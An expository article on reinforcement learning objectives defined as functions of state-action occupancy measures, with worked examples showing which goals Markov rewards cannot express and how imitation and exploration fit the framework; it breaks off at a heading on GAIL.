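# Agent objectives defined on state-action occupancy: which goals they express that scalar rewards do not

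## Occupancy measures, and why expected reward is a linear function of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The designer usually states the goal as a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward in the long run. The designer can also state the goal by scoring the behaviour's occupancy measure, which is how much time the agent spends taking each action in each situation. Any function can be used for the score. An ordinary reward corresponds to the simplest kind, a weighted sum of those times. Other functions express goals such as copying an expert's habits or covering an unknown space evenly.

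### Decision processes, policies and return

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which describe the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. At each time step t, the agent observes the state s_t and picks an action a_t, and the environment then moves to a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, defines the environment as everything outside the agent. The probability of each new state depends only on s_t and a_t, which is the Markov property that gives the model its name. The model also needs a probability distribution for the starting state and a reward r(s,a) for each state-action pair. Most papers on the subject assume finitely many states and actions, which makes the mathematics simplest.

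A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A stationary policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. A deterministic policy always gives one action probability 1.

An MDP can run forever, so total reward may not distinguish a better policy from a worse one. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a set of course notes, compares a policy that earns 1 per step with one that earns 2. The second looks better, but both totals are infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the two totals become 10 and 20. The return is this discounted sum, and the standard objective is its expected value over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

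The calculations that follow all use a small example with two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can *stay* or *go*. Going takes it to B, which is absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves. At each step in A, the agent's policy is to choose either action with probability 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9.

### Counting discounted time

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected share of discounted time that it spends in each state-action pair. Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 3*, of a reinforcement learning course at the Swiss university EPFL, gives the usual definition, here with the letter d:

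d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …, and P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the entries of d sum to 1, and d is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes d as what remains after averaging out time with a geometric distribution. If the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, then d(s,a) is the probability that the agent's last action is a, taken in state s.

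In the example, the agent is still in A at step t only if the coin has come up *stay* t times in a row, which has probability 0.5^t. Writing d(A) for the total over both actions in A,

d(A) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.182

and the rest of the time goes to B, so d(B) = 0.818. The coin is fair, so the time in A divides equally, with d(A,stay) = d(A,go) = 0.091.

These shares depend heavily on the discount factor. The same policy has d(A) = 0.667 when γ = 0.5 and d(A) = 0.020 when γ = 0.99. Cevher plots the same effect on a grid, where the starting position matters less as γ rises. The choice of γ is therefore part of any goal stated in shares of time. The average-reward version of the theory drops discounting and defines d(s,a) as the limit of (1/T) Σ P(s_t = s, a_t = a) over the first T steps as T grows. In the example, this definition puts all the time in B.

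### Expected return as an inner product

Expected return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, and the derivation is short. The reward at step t equals a sum over all state-action pairs, in which each r(s,a) is multiplied by an indicator: 1 if the agent is at that pair at step t, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of an indicator is just the probability of the event. Because expectations are linear, the sum over pairs can move outside the expectation (the infinite sum over time needs a further result, the dominated convergence theorem, which applies because the rewards have a bound). Each r(s,a) is the same at every step, so it also comes out of the sum over time. It then multiplies exactly the quantity that defines d(s,a):

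(1 − γ) × expected return = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), summed over all pairs (s,a)

The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies each reward by the corresponding occupancy and adds up the results. Suppose the reward in the example is 1 in B and 0 in A. The inner product is then 0.818, and dividing by 0.1 gives an expected return of 8.18. A direct calculation gives the same result. The agent is in B at step t with probability 1 − 0.5^t, and the discounted sum of these probabilities is 10 − 1.82 = 8.18.

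Some definitions leave out the factor 1 − γ, as in RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*. The entries of the occupancy measure then sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example, and the inner product gives the return directly.

A Markov reward assigns a fixed number to each state-action pair. Expected reward is linear in occupancy, which means that each unit of time spent in a pair adds the same amount, however much time the agent spends in that pair or any other.

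### Which occupancies are possible

Some distributions over state-action pairs are out of reach for every policy. The agent in the example cannot have d(B) = 1, because it starts in A. In general, the time spent in a state has to match the time that flows into it. For every state s,

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The left-hand side is the total time in s. On the right, the first term is the share that comes from starting there and the second is the share that comes from arriving there. In the example, the equation for A reads 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.091 = 0.182, and the equation for B reads 0.9 × (0.091 + 0.818) = 0.818. Both hold.

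Cevher explains that every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these flow constraints and has no negative entries, and that every d meeting both conditions is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. The conditions are all linear, so the solutions form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, like a polygon but possibly in many dimensions. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) have their agent optimise over this polytope. It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two achievable occupancies is also achievable.

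In the example, the polytope is a line segment. The policy that always goes is at one end, with d(A) = 0.1, and the policy that always stays is at the other, with d(A) = 1. A policy that goes with probability p has d(A) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9p). This is nonlinear in p, and the fair-coin policy (p = 0.5) is very close to the "always go" end. Expected return is therefore also nonlinear in p, but it is linear in d, so finding the best policy becomes a linear programme, the well-understood problem of maximising a linear function over a polytope. The programme has one unknown for each state-action pair and one equation for each state.

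A solution of the programme is an occupancy measure, and the agent needs a policy. Division recovers it:

π(a | s) = d(s,a) / Σ_a d(s,a)

For *go* in state A this gives 0.091 / 0.182 = 0.5, the probability from the fair coin. If the agent never visits a state, the denominator is zero and the policy can choose any action there. Zahavy and colleagues make all actions equally likely in such states.

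The same division works even when the occupancy measure came from a policy with a memory. RL Theory proves that, for a given starting distribution, every history-dependent policy has the same discounted occupancy measure as some stationary policy. Consider an agent in the example that goes at the first step with probability 10/11 and, if it did not go then, stays in A forever. Its occupancy measure has d(A) = 0.182 and d(A,go) = 0.091, the same values as the fair-coin policy, so every function of d gives the two agents the same value. Their individual runs differ, because this agent leaves at the first step or never, while the fair-coin agent may leave at any step. That difference matters when a designer scores the empirical occupancy of single runs.

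The theorem means that stationary policies are enough for goals defined on expected occupancy. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this can fail in the average-reward setting. When a policy can leave the agent in one of several separate closed regions, a stationary policy may not reach the optimum of a non-linear objective, and the agent may need a policy that changes with time.

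### From a reward to a general utility

The occupancy polytope depends on the environment, the starting distribution and the discount factor, but not on the reward. A designer can therefore keep the polytope and replace the inner product with any real-valued function U(d), called a general utility. The problem is then to find the occupancy measure in the polytope that maximizes U(d) and recover a policy from it by division. When U(d) = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), this is ordinary reinforcement learning. With any other U, the value of spending extra time in one state-action pair may depend on how the agent spends the rest of its time.

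This freedom makes the goal harder to think about. Santos (2024), in *Generalizing Objective-Specification in Markov Decision Processes*, remarks that the sequential side of the problem becomes "rather abstract", because the objective amounts to an ordering over distributions. Such a utility does not depend directly on the order of events. If the designer wants the agent to collect a key before it tries the door, d must reflect that order, for instance because the state records whether the agent holds the key.

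Here the agent always maximises U. Many papers minimise f = −U, including *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026), so the sign is easy to lose when moving between papers. In *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020), Zhang, Koppel and colleagues maximise, but they print their imitation objective as a distance from the demonstration. That formula needs a minus sign, because maximising the distance would drive the agent away from what it should copy.

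Most of the theory concerns concave utilities. U is concave if the score of an average of two occupancies is always at least the average of their two scores. Informally, the returns to any shift in the agent's time stay constant or diminish as the shift continues. A linear function meets this condition with equality, so every ordinary reward gives a concave utility. Concavity is useful because the set of occupancy measures is convex, so an occupancy measure that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

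A common concave utility is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads:

H(d) = −Σ d log d

Entropy is zero when the agent spends all its time in one state and highest when it divides its time equally among the states. The following values are for the two-state example and use natural logarithms.

| Policy in state A | d(A) | d(B) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
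| Always go | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Go with probability 1/2 | 0.182 | 0.818 | 0.474 |
| Go with probability 1/9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The first two rows also illustrate that entropy is concave. The average of their occupancies is (0.55, 0.45), which has an entropy of 0.688, while the average of their entropies is only 0.163. The best policy in the table has to randomise, and the proofs that some goals have no equivalent reward build on cases like this.

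The other function that appears constantly is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For an agent with occupancy d and a target occupancy d_E, perhaps an expert's, it is

KL(d ‖ d_E) = Σ d log(d / d_E)

KL(d ‖ d_E) is zero when d and d_E match and positive otherwise. Suppose the expert always goes, so that its state occupancy is (0.1, 0.9). The fair-coin policy then has a divergence of 0.031 from the expert. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.026, so KL divergence is not symmetric, and the designer has to choose a direction. The choice can matter a great deal, because KL(d ‖ d_E) is infinite if the agent spends any time in a state that the expert never enters. KL divergence is convex in d, so its negative is a concave utility.

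### Where the idea came from, and what people call it

Occupancy measures entered the study of decision processes through linear programming. In 1960 several researchers, including Alan Manne, published linear programmes for finding optimal policies. Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* has a chapter on what he called state-action frequencies and on problems with constraints, in which a limit on some cost is added to the programme as another linear inequality. Derman also showed that the set of long-run frequencies achievable across all policies is exactly the set of weighted averages of those of the deterministic stationary policies.

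Later work extended the approach beyond finite problems. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, recasts a process that unfolds in time as a static optimisation over a convex set of measures. One advantage Borkar names is that this formulation can handle constraints, which are awkward or impossible to handle with dynamic programming, the standard method of working backwards from future values. Six of the seven cost criteria that Borkar lists fit the convex formulation. The exception is a risk-sensitive criterion in which the costs of successive steps are multiplied instead of added.

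Operations researchers had also studied some non-linear objectives, including penalties for variance in the 1980s. Reinforcement learning researchers took up the general form between 2019 and 2021. In 2019, Elad Hazan and colleagues published a method with guarantees for maximising the entropy of state visits. Zhang and colleagues followed with work on concave utilities in general, and Zahavy and colleagues then showed that learning from an expert, exploration without a reward and constrained problems were all instances of one convex problem. The linear programme was about sixty years old by then. The newer contribution was to learn policies for these objectives from experience, without knowing the environment's transition probabilities, and to treat goals that had been studied separately as one problem.

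The names still vary from paper to paper, and so do the conventions behind them.

| Work | Name of the problem | Entries of d sum to | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with general utilities | 1/(1 − γ) | Maximise a concave function |
| Zahavy and colleagues | Convex MDP | 1 | Minimise a convex function |
| Santos and colleagues | General-utility MDP (GUMDP) | 1 | Minimise any function |
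| Milosevic and Scherf | Nonlinear MDP | 1 | Maximise a differentiable function under convex constraints |

GUMDP is a convenient name for the whole class because it places no condition on the shape of the objective. Convex MDP, convex reinforcement learning and concave-utility reinforcement learning all refer to the same part of that class, because minimising a convex f is the same as maximising the concave U = −f. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) follows these divisions, sorting problems into linear, convex and general-utility reinforcement learning. It also calls the occupancy measure the "successor measure". *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase "general utility" and the version of d that sums to 1.

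Dropping the factor 1 − γ does not change how an ordinary reward ranks policies, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same positive number. With a non-linear utility, however, it can change the objective. Entropy, for instance, is defined for shares that sum to 1, so Zhang and colleagues restore the factor before computing it.

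## Goals that no fixed reward can express

A general utility is harder to work with than a reward, so a designer needs a reason to use one. The most direct reason is that no Markov reward can express the goal. Such goals exist, but which ones qualify depends on the definition of "express", and the literature uses three.

### Three standards for expressing a goal

The weakest standard requires only that the policies that maximise expected return be exactly the ones the designer wants. A designer who wants one particular deterministic stationary policy can always use a reward of 1 when the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore regard this version of the question as close to trivial.

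A stronger standard requires a reward to reproduce the policy ordering, which ranks all policies from best to worst. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, motivate it with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines which policy is best, but not whether walking straight into the fire is worse than waiting at the start forever. The reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly because training often stops short of the best one. Skalse and Abate give the example of robotics, where finding the best policy is usually infeasible.

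The designer may also want to rank trajectories. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions in one run, and a reward expresses a ranking of trajectories if ordering the runs by their return gives the same ranking. Abel and colleagues give the example of reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

All three standards treat a reward as a way of writing down a preference. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the reward to a sentence's form and the preference to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ordering. Some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward function.

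### Every reward has a deterministic optimum

The simplest impossibility result is a lemma by Zahavy and colleagues that, for some MDP and some concave utility U, no Markov reward has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as U. The result holds even under the weakest standard for expressing a goal.

Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, because expected return is linear on the occupancy polytope and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies. If a policy randomises between two actions in a state that it visits, its occupancy lies on the line between the occupancies of two other policies, each of which always takes one of those actions in that state, so it cannot be a corner.

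The second step is to find a utility that no deterministic policy maximises. Entropy is one, and a single state with two actions, *left* and *right*, is enough. The agent is always in the same state, so if it goes left with probability p, then d(left) = p and d(right) = 1 − p, whatever the discount factor. For any reward, expected return (times 1 − γ) is

r(left) p + r(right) (1 − p) = r(right) + [r(left) − r(right)] p

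Expected reward is a straight line in p. The only optimum is p = 1 if the line slopes upwards and p = 0 if it slopes downwards. If the two rewards are equal, the line is flat and every p is optimal. Entropy is a curve with a single peak at p = 0.5.

| Share of time on *left* | Entropy | Return if only *left* pays 1 | Return if both pay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.9 | 1 |
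| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Equal rewards make the even split optimal, but they also make "always left" optimal, so an agent that learns from them has no incentive to settle on the even split. This is why the lemma compares whole sets of optima. In larger problems too, any reward that makes a randomised policy optimal also makes some deterministic policies optimal. Zahavy and colleagues avoid this by changing the reward during training.

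The lemma concerns stationary policies, but an agent with a memory could alternate between left and right without any randomness. With γ = 0.9, it would spend 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.526 of its discounted time on *left*, for an entropy of 0.692, which is nearly the maximum. The agent can produce the variety that the entropy goal requires by randomising or by remembering what it did, but a fixed reward gives it no reason to do either.

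Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning already optimises an objective of this kind. It adds a bonus to the reward when the policy spreads its probability over several actions. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* classes this objective as convex rather than linear, because the bonus depends on the policy and so is not a fixed number for each state-action pair.

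### Rankings of policies and of runs

Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and still find goals that no reward expresses. They study three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each type, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures.

Their main counterexample resembles the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are two states and two actions, A and B, and the agent should take a different action in each state. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses a version in which the agent starts in either state with equal probability and every action takes it to the other state. The designer wants the policies AB and BA to beat AA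 and BB, where the first letter is the action taken in state 1 and the second is the action taken in state 2.

The agent spends half its time in each state whatever it does. AB and AA differ only in state 2, so AB beats AA only if r(2,B) > r(2,A). BA and BB also differ only in state 2, so BA beats BB only if r(2,A) > r(2,B). No reward satisfies both conditions.

This follows from the policies' occupancy measures. The average occupancy of AB and BA is 0.25 on each of the four state-action pairs, and so is the average occupancy of AA and BB. A linear function must therefore give the two good policies, AB and BA, the same average score as the two bad ones. A non-linear function can separate them. If d(A) is the total occupancy of action A, the concave utility −|d(A) − 0.5| gives 0 to both good policies and −0.5 to both bad ones.

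A reward can fail to express a goal only because all acceptable policies must have exactly the same return. Suppose AA, AB and BA are acceptable and BB is not. If the first three have the same return, then by the same averages BB must have it too. But if the acceptable policies only need higher returns than BB, a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B is enough, since AA then scores 1, AB and BA score 0.5, and BB scores 0. Abel and colleagues consider both definitions of acceptability, and no reward expresses the XOR task under either.

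Another example is the goal of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the agent's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. If the state also included the agent's last move, a reward for repeating that move would work.

An ordering of trajectories may also be impossible to express with a reward, for a similar reason. In the single state with actions A and B, a designer might prefer the two-step runs A,B and B,A to the runs A,A and B,B. The return of A,B is r(A) + γ r(B), which exceeds the return of A,A only if r(B) > r(A). But B,A exceeds B,B only if r(A) > r(B), so no fixed reward produces this ordering.

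Because return is linear in occupancy, linear programming can determine whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues' algorithm for acceptable policies first computes the discounted visits of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It then solves for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and maximise the margin by which those returns exceed the others. If the maximum margin is positive, the algorithm outputs the reward; otherwise, no suitable reward exists. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the reward can take any value, but the design problem becomes NP-hard if the reward can take only finitely many values.

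Abel and colleagues used this algorithm to estimate how common the failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and varied features such as the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the counterexamples are not rare accidents, but real designers do not pick policies at random, so the figures do not measure how often a real goal would fail.

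A second experiment tested a reward that the algorithm had designed for a 4×3 grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent moves in a safe direction and relies on slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly learned one of these policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that were close to the acceptable ones but did not always match them.

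### Combining rewards and reshaping the return

Designers often want to combine or adjust one or more existing rewards, and it would be convenient to express the result as a single new reward. Skalse and Abate ask whether this is possible, working with policy orderings and a fixed environment and discount factor.

Suppose the designer's ranking depends only on the expected returns of k rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can produce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the k rewards does. If two occupancies give the same k returns, the designer ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns. Expected return is linear in occupancy, and a linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those functions.

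This excludes most rules people use to combine objectives, such as maximising the lowest of several returns. In the one-state example, suppose *left* gives 1 unit of the first reward and *right* gives 1 unit of the second. The returns are p and 1 − p, and the lower of the two is highest at p = 0.5, but no reward makes p = 0.5 the only optimum. Two other excluded rules are counting how many returns reach a threshold, and maximising one return as long as another is high enough. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a constraint that every policy satisfies.

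The minimum rule does not require memory, although Skalse and Abate explain it by saying that the agent may need to remember how much of each reward it has collected. The rule depends on expected returns, which depend only on the occupancy measure, so an agent that flips a coin at each step does as well as one that keeps count. No fixed reward can express the rule because, by Zahavy and colleagues' lemma, a reward always has a deterministic optimum.

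The next result is about adjusting the return of each run. An agent might have to choose between a certain return of 5 and a gamble that returns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the certain 5. Economists often model caution by applying a concave function to the payoff. With a square root, the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble has an expected score of 1.66.

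Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no second reward can have a return equal to the square root of the first reward's return on every run. If two rewards rank all trajectories in the same way, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. None of the standard risk-averse functions, including the square root, has this form. A return adds up the rewards from each step, and the reward at each step does not depend on the earlier ones, but under a square root each extra unit should count for less the more the agent already has.

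The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment never produces. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state reveals the agent's whole history, so a second reward can reproduce any function of the return. Skalse and Abate consider this exception unhelpful because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the new reward would not work in a different one.

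### Comparing seventeen kinds of objective

These results show that Markov rewards cannot express some goals, but not which alternatives can. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, or ways to state an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of stationary policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms. The following table covers some of the formalisms.

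| Formalism | What determines a policy's score | An ordering it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of fixed rewards | XOR |
| Regularised reward | The same, plus a term for how the policy spreads its choices in each state | XOR |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of rewards that can change with a finite memory | "Always stay" above all other policies, with the others tied |
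| Limit-average reward | Long-run average reward | Any preference about early steps only |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies a logical formula | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Function of trajectories | Expected value of any score for the whole run | A probability threshold |
| Function of occupancy | Any number computed from d | Lexicographic rankings |

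In the reward machines entry, the agent can stay in a state or leave it for good. With discounting, a tiny probability of leaving has a tiny effect on the return, so "always stay" cannot have a strictly higher return than a set of policies that all have equal returns and come arbitrarily close to it. A function of occupancy can express this preference because it can be discontinuous. For example, it can equal 1 if the agent spends all its time in the first state and 0 otherwise.

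Functions of occupancy are very expressive. Subramani and colleagues prove that these functions can produce exactly the same orderings as two other formalisms. One is functions of trajectory lotteries, which are the probability distributions over runs that policies generate. The other is outer multi-objective reinforcement learning, which computes several expected returns and then applies any function to them.

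The match with trajectory lotteries holds because an occupancy measure determines its stationary policy in every state the policy visits, and the policy and the environment together determine the probability of every run. This is surprising, because an occupancy measure appears to contain much less information than a distribution over whole runs. The match with multiple rewards is simpler. If each transition has its own reward function, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for everything else, the expected returns are the entries of the occupancy measure. This requires one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 400 for an environment with ten states and four actions.

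The probability threshold separates functions of occupancy from functions of trajectories. Suppose the agent makes one choice at the start, left or right, and then stays where it arrives. The designer wants the agent to go left with probability at least 0.5 and does not care about anything else. If p is the probability of going left, a function of trajectories can only give the policy a score of

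p × (score of the left run) + (1 − p) × (score of the right run)

This is another straight line. All policies with p between 0.5 and 1 should tie, so the line has to be flat there. But then it is flat everywhere, and p = 0.4 ties with p = 0.6. A function of occupancy can express this goal. With γ = 0.9, the occupancy of going left at the start is 0.1p, so the utility can be 1 if this is at least 0.05 and 0 otherwise.

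No function of trajectories can express the goal in this example, and such functions include every reward machine, every formula of temporal logic and every risk-averse function of the return. A more powerful memory does not help. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that require counting, which a finite memory generally cannot handle, but its rewards still depend only on what happens in the run, whereas a threshold constrains the probabilities themselves. Threshold goals conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice, which some people take as a reason not to want them.

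### Where functions of occupancy stop

The equivalence with trajectory lotteries holds only for stationary policies, as Subramani and colleagues acknowledge. In the stay-or-go example, every function of occupancy gives the same value to the fair-coin agent and the agent that either leaves A at the first step or never leaves. If the designer wants the agent to reach B eventually, the first agent succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 10/11. A function of trajectories can distinguish them by assigning 1 to every run that reaches B and 0 to every other run. When agents can have memory, neither formalism can express every goal that the other can.

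Some orderings of stationary policies also cannot be represented by any real-valued utility U. One example is a lexicographic ranking, which compares policies by one expected return and uses a second only to break ties. Suppose both returns can vary continuously and independently. For each value of the first return, U would need a separate, non-overlapping interval of numbers to rank the values of the second. Each interval would contain a rational number, but there are only countably many rationals and uncountably many values of the first return, so no such U exists. If only deterministic policies matter, there are finitely many to rank, and a weighted sum of the two returns with a large enough weight on the first reproduces the ranking exactly.

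An objective defined on occupancy also cannot depend on what the agent would do in states it never reaches. In one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, two policies differ only in an unreachable state, so their occupancy measures are identical, but the designer accepts just one of them. A designer might care, for example, how the agent would act in an emergency that never occurs in the training environment. To express that preference, the designer would have to score the policy directly or change the environment so that the emergency sometimes happens.

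The comparison also favours functions of occupancy by letting the designer choose a new U for each environment, when real designers often do not know the environment in advance. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising the states from which there is no way back. No single reward works in all environments, because those states change. A fixed U has the same weakness. An agent that enters a room and stays there has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same utility, whether or not the door locks behind it. Abel and colleagues prove a related result for rewards, that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no reward that suits them all.

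In practice, the most serious restriction is on the shape of U. The equivalence holds only if U can be any function, including one with jumps. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with continuous or differentiable functions, or with a limit on the number of rewards, and they leave open how much of the extra expressive power agents could use. Even the "general utility" class in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations* requires a differentiable function, which excludes the probability threshold when it is written as a step from 0 to 1.

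Concave utilities are a smaller class again. If two occupancies are equally good, a concave U must rate their average at least as highly, so it cannot express a preference for committing to one of them over mixing them. In the one-state example, a designer may be happy with "always left" or "always right" but dislike any mixture, and no concave utility expresses this preference. The choice of utility also affects how a randomizing agent scores in the XOR task. Subramani and colleagues express that task with the absolute value of an expected return, which is not concave, and an agent that flips a fair coin in both states then scores as badly as AA and BB. Under the concave utility −|d(A) − 0.5|, the same agent ties with AB and BA.

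Concave utilities can still express goals that no function of trajectories can. If the designer replaces the threshold with the smaller of p and 0.5, the score rises until the agent goes left half the time and then stays flat. The straight-line argument still applies. The strongest learning guarantees are also for concave utilities, including those in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), which scores the agent on its expected occupancy.

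## Imitation, pure exploration and diverse skills as occupancy objectives

Researchers were training agents on non-linear functions of occupancy before anyone proved that rewards cannot express such functions. Their goals included copying an expert, exploring an environment without rewards, and learning a set of different behaviours, or skills. The following table gives typical utilities for these goals, where d_E is the expert's occupancy measure, p* is a target distribution over states, d_z is the occupancy of skill z, and d̄ is the average occupancy of the skills.

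| Goal | Utility to maximise | What scores highest | Concave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Minus a distance between d and d_E | The expert's own division of time | Yes |
| Pure exploration | H(d), over states | Equal time in every state, if possible | Yes |
| Matching a target | −KL(d ‖ p*) | The target's shares | Yes |
| Diverse skills | Average of KL(d_z ‖ d̄) over skills | Policies that visit different states | No |

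### Matching an expert's averages

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that they can drive well but do not believe they could write down a reward for it. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else, and a reward needs an exact weight for each. It is easier to demonstrate driving and have the agent learn from that.

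In their method, the designer lists k features of the state, such as "the car is in the right lane", each with a value between 0 and 1. The feature expectations μ of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features. They are linear in occupancy, like an expected return. The utility is

U(d) = −‖μ(d) − μ_E‖

where μ_E holds the expert's feature expectations and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. The maximum is 0, which the agent reaches when its averages equal the expert's. U is concave because the distance to a fixed point is convex and μ is linear in d. If there is a separate feature for every state-action pair, matching the features means matching the whole occupancy measure.

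This utility works for a whole family of unknown rewards. Suppose the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The return is the same weighted sum of the feature expectations. If the agent's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's return, whatever the weights are. The designer therefore does not need to know the reward, and Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover it.

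The algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, then trains a policy that is optimal for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to ε. The designer can then inspect the policies and choose one, or let the agent pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its averages as close as possible to the expert's. The random choice is useful because each policy in the collection is optimal for some fixed reward, while the expert's averages may lie between those of the policies.

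Abbeel and Ng also prove a bound on how many demonstrations are enough. With 15 features and γ = 0.9, about 19,000 demonstrations bring the agent within 1 unit of the expert's return with 95% probability, on a scale where the highest possible return is 10. In their experiments, far fewer were enough. One of the two researchers drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the agent imitated all five recognisably. For two of the styles, the next table shows the share of time that some of the features were present. "Nice" means avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane, and "nasty" means hitting as many cars as possible.

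| Driver | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, human | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Nice, agent | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Nasty, human | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Nasty, agent | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Abbeel and Ng selected a single policy by inspection for each agent in the table, so each agent was trained on one fixed reward. The nasty agent hits cars about as often as the human did, but it spends much more time in the right lane than in the middle lane, whereas the human divided the time equally between the two. A fixed reward can easily produce this kind of mismatch, but part of it may also be due to Abbeel and Ng solving only a simplified, discretised version of the driving problem.

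### Why the expert's reward may not reproduce the expert

Suppose a commuter has two equally fast routes to work and takes the first on 70% of days. Under a reward for arriving quickly, this behaviour is optimal, but so is always taking the first route. An agent that learns from this reward therefore has no incentive to copy the 70/30 split. That doesn't matter if the designer only wants the agent to arrive on time, but an agent meant to represent commuters in a traffic simulation needs to reproduce the split.

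With a bonus for action entropy, a reward can make the agent match the expert's 70/30 split. If the choice of route is a single state with two actions, with rewards of log 0.7 = −0.357 for the first and log 0.3 = −1.204 for the second, an agent without the bonus always takes the first. Adding the entropy of the agent's choice makes the total score −KL(p ‖ expert), where p is the agent's split, and the only maximum is at 70/30.

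Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a general version of this. They consider inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) and then running reinforcement learning on that reward. If both stages include the entropy bonus and the inferred reward is neither restricted nor penalised, the final policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. A fixed reward can therefore reproduce a mixture when combined with an entropy bonus, but the complete objective is then no longer a Markov reward, and the reward has to be tuned to the expert.

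### GAIL

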